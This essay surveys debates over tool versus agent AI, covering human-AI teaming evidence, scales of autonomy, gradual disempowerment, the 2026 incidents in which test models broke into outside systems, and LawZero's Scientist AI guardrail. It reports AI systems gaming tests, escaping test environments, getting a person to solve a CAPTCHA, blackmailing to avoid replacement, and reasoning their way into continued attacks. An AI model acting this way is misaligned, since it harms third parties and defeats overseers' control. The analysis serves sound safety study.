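Drexler's proposal for many separate AI services, which Alexander reviewed, challenges the idea that anyone needs a general agent. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. To keep adding services, a society needs a good way of developing them, and AI can automate that work too. An agent is then one kind of product and does not have to invent all the others. Drexler accepts stable agents with bounded tasks but objects to building a single system that pursues broad goals and rewrites itself, because the services would already supply anything useful it could do.

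Drexler also has an answer to the bottleneck. In research on basic AI methods, he distinguishes people who participate in the process, and can delay it, from those who guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, and those who monitor it for danger. Guiding and monitoring don't have to hold up each step. An insurer could copy this by having the employee examine a sample of finished decisions. This would remove the delay, but she could no longer stop a wrong decision before it reached the customer. Drexler limits his claim to basic research, which need not affect the outside world directly, and says applications raise different problems.

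He separates tactical applications from strategic ones. He expects AI to take direct control of missile guidance and trading, where speed decides who wins. Strategy leaves more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can also decide slowly, in advance, on a fast response. American nuclear strategy provides for immediate retaliation, but planners revise it over decades. The weakness, which Wiener identified, is that people who approve a plan for a swift response have to foresee the situations in which the machine will carry it out.

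Drexler argues that nobody needs a general agent, but he thinks it likely that someone will build one "unless actively prevented". His reasons are that many people want to, and that the AI services that make such agents unnecessary would also make them easier to build.

### Control as a growing part of work

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Gwern about requiring a person to approve every action. They write that such a reviewer usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They do not conclude that people will lose control, because they consider approval of every action an extreme form of control. A company can also audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible,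 and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Most people once did manual work, and many factory workers now supervise machines that do it. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, secure their loads and deal with customers, which will be harder to automate than driving on a highway.

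Control may take up a growing share of people's working hours even as the total time spent on it falls. If control takes up 10% of working hours today and 80% in future, but total hours fall by 95%, the hours spent on control fall by 60%. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with factories for another reason. When machines replaced muscles, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to once machines did that work too.

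Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to be the main force keeping people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Where the market falls short, they think liability and regulation should make companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. This would correct the insurer's calculation. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

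Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and the case also supports Gwern's argument. Waymo succeeded by removing the driver carefully, and the only human control left on the company's side is its remote staff.

The case also depends on harm being easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as an example where it was not. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, companies competed to rely on them more heavily, and regulators were slow to respond. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, so it does not cover drone warfare, which Gwern regards as one of the areas where the pressure is greatest.

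### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess shows how long a person can remain useful beside an improving machine. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue. Each player could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. The hope was for engines to calculate and people to supply judgement and long-term plans. Later "freestyle" tournaments let teams use any computers. According to *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, an article on Chess.com, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments in 2005 because they knew when to trust their machines and when to overrule them.

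Writers on work and technology took this as a hopeful model. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) states that the teams of 2005 to 2008 outperformed the best humans and the best machines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* found less clear results when it used a stronger, later engine to grade 850 performances by teams from those years and about as many by engines alone. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the later engine's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors.

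By Gwern's account, the balance changed in about 2007, as opponents' engines increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) gives a reason that also applies to human backups: as the machine gets better, a person can improve fewer of its moves but can still spoil any of them. People contributed instead by choosing, configuring and tuning the engines, and ordinary chess skill became a poorer guide to who would win.

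Software has since taken over part of that job too. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the human's main task had been to decide which engine to follow when they disagreed, and that a program now does this. Software also did the choosing in Shoresh's experiment. He paired an engine with a program that imitates human players, and found that choosing well between them could in principle make the pair stronger than either alone, so the human style of play still had something to offer.

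Trust in engines grew as well. Stockfish 12, a free engine, was about 130 rating points stronger than the previous version, enough to score about 68% against it by the usual formula. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), players had sometimes doubted engines' judgement of slow, strategic positions, and the new kind of engine almost entirely ended those doubts. Players now try to understand a recommended move instead of questioning it.

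A person should have the best chance of adding something to an engine's play in correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and can usually consult engines. Jon Edwards, a world champion in this form of the game, thinks people can still add a little. In American Chess Magazine (2023) he describes steering towards positions with fixed pawns and a long struggle ahead, even when the engine rates them as exactly equal. He also warns against indulging human preferences, since playing his own favourite defence would risk a loss. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds that draws are nearly inevitable among the highest-rated players, which leaves very little room for anyone's contribution to show in the results.

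In December 2018 Gwern forecast that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. avturchin (2018) shared the forecast on LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*, where a reader objected that we can learn little about most human work from games with fixed rules and full information. Gwern replied that, if so, Cowen and Kasparov should not have drawn hopeful lessons from the same games. That is a fair criticism of them, but it does not answer the objection. A chess engine has an exact definition of winning, whereas an insurer's AI may have no exact definition of a fair decision.

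### Teams in experiments

Evidence from other kinds of work is less favourable to human-AI teams than most people would guess, though the result depends on whether the team is compared with the person or the AI working alone. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 90%, and the two together get 85%. The team does 15 points better than the person alone but 5 points worse than the AI alone. Researchers call the improvement over the person augmentation, and they use the term synergy only when the team beats whichever partner does better alone.

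*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from earlier experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, teams of humans and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread.

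The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers:

| Team compared with | Results | Average difference, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 1,955 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
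| The better of the person and the AI | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means an average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The second means the better partner working alone would outscore an average team about 64% of the time.

The negative figure does not mean that organisations should always remove the person, because when the person outperforms the AI, it is the AI that lowers the team's performance. The comparison also slightly disadvantages teams. When a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in a given experiment, and the researchers compare the team with that higher score. Only 171 results included the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

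In most of the experiments, a person and an AI worked on the same task, which is only one way to organise a team. In the 2024 data, four of the 370 results came from experiments that divided the work between them in advance. In the newer data, teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have had other advantages. But it is consistent with the history of chess, where people stayed useful longer for choosing between engines than for giving a second opinion on moves.

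### Gradual disempowerment

An insurer that drops its reviewers changes little by itself. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask what would happen if nearly every organisation did the same. They call the result "gradual disempowerment". Their argument requires no rebellion by AI and no sudden leap in its abilities. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
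2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The drift spreads, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law and the new law makes it wealthier.
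6. If it goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or reverse the process, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

A ruler who could replace all soldiers, clerks and taxpayers with machines would no longer have to keep most of them willing to cooperate. States that live on oil are partly comparable, because some of their governments depend little on taxpayers and give them little attention. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are strong beforehand.

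Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the third step, since they expect people to remain necessary as controllers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that in this account every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. New technology has often caused conflict, and people would probably organise, vote and protest against losing their place. He expects the reaction to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming.

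A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people who wait to resist until they are no longer needed may be too late. The early reaction Jedlička describes would avoid this problem, provided that people see the danger while they still have bargaining power. Slow change makes the danger harder to see in time, because no single step looks worth a strike. His objection therefore makes the outcome less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

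A commenter in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong discussion, holds that corrigible AI would solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. It would help if the corrections came from people in general. But in practice most AI systems will answer to a company or a ministry, and an AI that obeys a company may speed up disempowerment if the company no longer depends on people.

The last step is also open to doubt. In a very rich automated economy, feeding and housing everyone might take a tiny share of output, so people could lose most of their economic importance and still live well. Their safety would depend on who decided whether to keep paying for this, as would the dividends in the Foresight Institute's scenario.

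### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how very general AI would work. A few months after ChatGPT's release, Ben West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right. One member replied that both sides had been "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than the supporters of tools expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another thought agents were plainly on the way, but would admit to having been very wrong if in five years the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions without people, provided nobody had agreed to hold agents back.

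That deadline is in 2028, but companies already sell agents that carry out long series of actions. The other forecasts have had mixed results:

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012: general AI will be a tool by default | True of the first popular chatbots; companies then turned the same kind of model into agents |
| Gwern, 2016: agents will be worth more to buyers | Broadly borne out, though many people still use AI only for advice |
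| Gwern, 2016: agents will be more intelligent | Partly right: broad ability came first from predicting text, and training by reward then added to it |
| Gwern, 2018: no human–machine team stays useful for more than ten years | Close for chess; undecided for most work |
| Drexler, 2019: bounded services will make a general agent unnecessary | One general model now supplies many services, but usually within limits that its developers set |
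| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: control will take up more of people's work | Too early to judge |

Gwern came closest to predicting what companies would sell, but he expected acting to matter for learning earlier than it did. Language models learned a great deal from text people had written, without running experiments. He later noted that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text, and that this had made him take the risk of planning inside a tool more seriously.

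## Where present AI systems fall between tool and agent

Companies now sell chatbots and agents that run on the same models, so "AI" can mean products at very different points between tool and agent. The five questions about the journey across the city help to place them. A programmer might use four such products: a chatbot that writes code when she asks, a code-completion aid that suggests the next few lines as she types, a coding agent that takes a task and edits files and runs programs by itself, and a team of agents that works through a list of jobs overnight.

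| | Chatbot | Code completion | Coding agent | Team of agents left to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The programmer, with each message | The software, as she types | The programmer, with each task | A schedule or queue that somebody set up |
| Who chooses the goal? | The programmer | The programmer, though the software has to guess it | The programmer | The programmer sets the overall aim; a coordinating agent divides it into tasks |
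| Who chooses the means? | The model proposes; she picks | The model proposes a few lines; she accepts or ignores them | The agent | The agents |
| Who carries them out? | She copies the code and runs it | She inserts the lines with a keystroke | The agent, with her approval if the settings require it | The agents |
| Who can stop it? | The programmer | The programmer, by typing on | The programmer, if she is watching | Whoever can end the run, once somebody notices a problem |

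Code completion resembles lane-keeping, because it starts without a request but is a tool in almost every other respect.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved through some of these columns. They used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into text editors, and later had agents that could write and edit whole files. Outside programming, many people still use chatbots much as the table describes. In a summary of research on conversations with its Claude models, Anthropic reports that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted the output instead of using it word for word.

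The last column is no longer unusual in software work. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes a coordinating program that turns a backlog into continuous work, so a person steps in only when something fails. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent-workday is also eight hours, a researcher who only supervised would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

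The goal can also be more or less open. Anthropic gives three examples from an engineer's career: repairing a button that doesn't work, finding out why a network slows down under load, and deciding what the team should build next. The first gives the engineer little choice, the second lets her choose the means, and the third lets her choose the goal as well. A coding agent that does the first two kinds of work is still pursuing a goal someone else set.

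### One model at five levels of autonomy

Settings alone can move a product most of the way across the table. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from how capable the agent is. To show how, they imagine an agent that always has the same model, software and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

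| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks about her priorities | Pause it, comment and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Does the research and asks only for passwords or sign-off | Approve or refuse |
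| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the log and use an emergency off switch |

Even at level 5, where the user no longer directs the agent or approves its actions, the user can still stop it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest two exceptions. The first is when developers can show that human intervention makes the result worse, as it did in later computer chess. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

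*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to classify the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, with stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues warn against relying on the level alone, because a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does without approval poses similar risks.

They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new software or a new environment. To find an agent's level, testers would let it work alone, then gradually add human help until it passed enough tasks. If the pass mark is 90% and an agent scores 70% alone, 82% with approvals and 93% with consultation, it is a level 3 agent.

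This test undermines the distinction between autonomy and ability. If the developer swaps in a better model that scores 90% on its own, the agent moves to level 5, although nobody has changed what it may do without asking. A certificate would be more informative if it were based on the permissions the software enforces.

### What the settings do not change

Changing the scaffold or its permissions does not alter the numbers inside the model, so the model keeps whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

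One such tendency is cheating on tests. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The model sometimes wrote code that simply returned the expected answers, or changed the tests to match its code. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but training by reward favours whatever scores well. A programmer using a chatbot may notice the bad code when she tries it, but a team of agents left to run can mark the job as finished, and other agents may then build on it.

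The scaffold can still affect how well a model works. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite an experiment in which researchers redesigned the commands and feedback that a coding agent received, and argued that this materially changed its behaviour. Zhu and Cai therefore treat an agent as a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment, and whoever gives it authority to act. They object to placing agents on a single scale of autonomy, because a strong model may have no authority while a weak one has broad access to accounts.

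Developers usually have to retrain a model to change one of its tendencies. Restricting the model's permissions is a quicker way to limit the damage, but it works only for actions the restrictions cover.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who later argued that agents wear down the people supervising them, had already proposed a limit on what developers should build. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model controls the program around it:

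| Type of system | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program only displays or processes its output | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | What to do, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
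| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues examine how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow. In the first four types, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that nobody foresaw, and steps that are each safe may combine to do harm. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and recommend agents over which people keep some control.

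They consider the objection that fully autonomous systems might compensate for human error or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that even a very general AI should remain under some human control. That is a reasonable preference, but they also find that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. They show that risks rise with autonomy, but not where those risks begin to exceed the benefits.

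Their historical example supports a different limit from the one they propose. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the mistake by comparing warning systems. This false alarm is a good reason to require a human decision before an irreversible action, whether or not the machine writes code.

Writing code is also an awkward threshold for full autonomy because coding agents do it routinely. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues limit full autonomy to systems whose code goes "beyond predefined constraints", but their table omits this condition. By the table, a coding agent that waits for approval before every command is fully autonomous, yet it would be near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.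 One scale in the survey reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight. "Fully autonomous" may therefore describe a product already on sale or one that does not exist, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would have to specify which it covers.

### How much autonomy people give agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and uses a five-level scale of autonomy, with level 5 the most autonomous. It places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while someone is designing them, but at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. A buyer who judged such an agent by how closely she directed it during set-up would therefore underestimate its autonomy.

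The AI Agent Index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, and it reports that only four of its 30 entries drew substantive comments. Developers also disclose much more about features than about safety, so the levels are better documented than the precautions.

Usage records can show how much of this autonomy people actually grant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the model's ability.

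Experienced users supervised the agent differently from beginners:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The interruptions are encouraging, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. The study doesn't show how many mistakes users missed, so we can't tell from it what share they catch.

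The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. This fits the argument that human approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code also did some of the checking itself, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

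In a sample of nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the work later or whether some actions were only simulations. Nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse, so the figures may get worse as agents spread to other work.

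Google's figures show that AI can write most of a company's code while people still take part in most of the work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review this code, and that the share was 25% in October 2024. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute and about 12% did not, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. "Steer or contribute" could mean writing half the program or correcting one instruction, so the figure shows that most changes needed people, but not how much those people did.

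A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible, because a tool can also give that kind of help.

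### Models that entered real systems

Four incidents in 2026 show why the choice between "tool" and "agent" matters. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

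The testers started each run and chose the goal, which was to find a hidden piece of information. The models decided how to pursue it and carried out the steps. The testers could have stopped the runs, but Anthropic discovered the break-ins only later, when it searched its records. In one case, the model attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort the task. By the five questions, these systems were tool-like in how they started and in whose goal they pursued, and agentic in everything they did next. They were also working in what was meant to be a closed environment, which is one of Feng and colleagues' two exceptions for level 5 agents, but the safety of that exception depends on the barrier holding.

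Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. By August it gave two explanations, with TechSpot quoting it as admitting a "failure of operational security" and saying that its models are not "perfectly aligned". In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight.

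### Badly deployed tools or systems with initiative

On one reading, the people who deployed the models were at fault. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called a similar breach by OpenAI's models "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he draws the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Sophos sells computer security, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

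In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a philosophical case against treating such systems as rebels. They discuss the OpenAI breach and an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid replacement. They find the usual fear of rogue AI contradictory because it requires an intelligence general enough to overpower everyone but unable to see that its instructions have become absurd. A truly general intelligence, in their view, would step back and question the instructions. They argue that language models cannot do this because they are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions began. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of the models' generality and that a model cannot take responsibility for what it does.

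The alleged contradiction holds only if a system that understands an instruction is absurd will stop following it. But a system might recognise the harm and continue because its training rewarded finishing the task. Being a plot extender doesn't make a model tool-like either. If a scaffold gives the model internet access, it can commit a burglary by extending a story about one.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs are not just tools. Developers grow them through training rather than craft them part by part, so they cannot make a docile tool merely by wanting one. Training that makes models more effective also tends to make them more driven. The paper's examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines. It compares such a model to a screwdriver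 that plans and carries out its own escape from the toolbox. It adds that companies are making AIs agentic on purpose, because customers and investors want agentic AIs.

These examples show models taking initiative in choosing means, but not choosing their own final goals. A driverless taxi also chooses means that nobody specified, but its designers restricted it to driving. A language model with a general scaffold can find means that its developers never considered. That is enough to refute the claim that these systems are "just tools", but it does not settle how much of the blame belongs to the deployment.

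Experiments can help to separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and also built a simulated version in which it could compare models:

| What Anthropic changed | Expected if deployment was the whole problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real | The model stops | It continued until the evidence was unambiguous |
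| Gave Claude Opus 4.7 signs that nobody had authorised the attack | The model stops | It attacked much less often |
| Put different models in the same simulated situation | Similar behaviour | Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% |

The second result supports the deployment explanation, since better information would have prevented many of Opus 4.7's attacks. The first and third suggest it is incomplete, because Mythos 5 carried on despite better information and the newer models behaved differently in the same set-up. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. An accidental connection cannot explain that case, though the testers had again switched off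 the usual safeguards.

Evidence of a goal beyond the task would require a different experiment. Testers could give a model an easy, permitted way to finish or abandon its task and see whether it still entered outside systems. If it did, the task would no longer explain its behaviour. If it stopped, this would suggest that it had been acting to complete the task. Such behaviour could still be dangerous, but it would be easier to limit through instructions and permissions.

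Archer and Suhendra's theory is harder to test. One of Anthropic's internal models did step back, ending its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. But in most reruns it continued, so the stop may have been luck. A model that reliably questioned its instructions in unfamiliar situations would count against the theory. The theory's defenders could reply that the model was only continuing a story about a careful agent, but then the theory would no longer predict what models do and would concern only whether they can bear responsibility.

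All such experiments are also hard to interpret because models may act differently when they believe their surroundings are simulated. In the simulated version, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Their 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would act harmfully on the real internet, or the same biased reasoning may lead them to call the real internet a simulation too.

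## Designs for capable AI that does not pursue goals of its own

The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were skilled, had internet access and kept pursuing a task. By the three-pillar account of agency, removing either the access or the pursuit of goals should remove most of the danger, so a developer could keep the skill. The most detailed plan for doing this is Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal non-profit LawZero. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* and Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models both propose allowing agents more freedom.

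| Proposal | What it restricts | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | How developers train the model, and which answers leave the system | The developer, and under Bengio's plan a treaty between countries |
| Keep The Future Human | Combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Governments |
| Microsoft's draft code | What a model may put ahead of human control | Microsoft |

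### Sorting facts from claims

People write to persuade, please and get what they want, so a language model that learns to continue their text may also learn to imitate their aims. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the text but changing what the model learns from it. For example, the model could learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth without accepting his false claim.

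Software therefore sorts the data before training. It labels direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It labels everything else as a statement made by a particular source. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the system should learn more about the people who make such claims, without coming to agree with them.

The developers then train a neural network, called the predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The estimates should match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from fixed starting beliefs and all the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds that whenever a record contains a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it.

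*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose that 95% of companies with safe products say this, but so do 80% of companies with unsafe ones. A predictor that initially put the probability that the product is safe at 50% should then raise it only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The system can average over these estimates to reach a final answer. Fornasiere and colleagues think it does not matter if the Explainer sometimes produces misleading arguments, provided that the predictor evaluates them neutrally.

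The least certain step is whether the predictor can take the meaning of "this is true" that it learned from verified facts in mathematics and measurements and apply it to subjects like politics or psychology, where nearly all claims are unverified. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) could not completely rule out that this meaning would drift, and he suggested tests to detect it.

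### Training without a stake in the outcome

Even an accurate predictor might steer events, because a system rewarded for future accuracy would gain from making the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes sure of it by playing badly for Brazil. To remove this incentive, LawZero requires "consequence invariance", which means that nothing in training may depend on what happens in the world because of the predictor's answers. Developers may not reward the predictor for good effects, or even choose between two versions by how accurate each was after release.

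This is a more careful version of Karnofsky's defence of tool AI, which worked only if programmers kept the reader's reaction out of the score. Answers can still have effects. If voters trusted the system, whichever candidate it predicted would win an election might win because of the prediction. The scaffold therefore queries the predictor about what would happen if a particular forecast were published, and each such query has a single answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold must still choose which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues want developers to write down the criteria for this choice so that outsiders can audit them.

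The design also limits what the system can do, since the predictor only returns probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions, and not what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do in their position. This restriction alone would not stop much misuse, because a user with a list of recipes could ask whether each one would work.

### The guardrail

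The scaffold therefore checks each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then checks how likely serious harm would be if the user saw that figure and if the user did not. If releasing the figure carries a 30% chance of harm, the user gets no prediction.

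LawZero expects to use the same check on other companies' agents. For instance, an agent might propose installing a software patch. Bengio and colleagues' rule compares the odds of harm with and without the release of an answer, and a developer could apply it to actions too. Suppose that the harm is a leak of customer records, and that the guardrail blocks any patch that at least doubles the odds of one:

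| Proposed patch | Chance of a leak without it | Chance with it | Odds multiplied by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.12% | 1.2 | Allow |
| B | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | Block |
| C, during an attack | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | Allow |

Patch C passes although it adds 10 percentage points of risk, about five times as much as patch B. A developer could prevent this by also limiting the absolute increase in risk. Bengio and colleagues' rule also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, and they accept that situations where doing nothing is risky need separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 500 approved actions raises the odds of harm by 1%, together they could multiply the odds by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

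### What the safety argument proves

A guardrail's reliability depends on how accurately it estimates harm. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a predictor whose errors are dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a limit set by the designers, compared with never answering.

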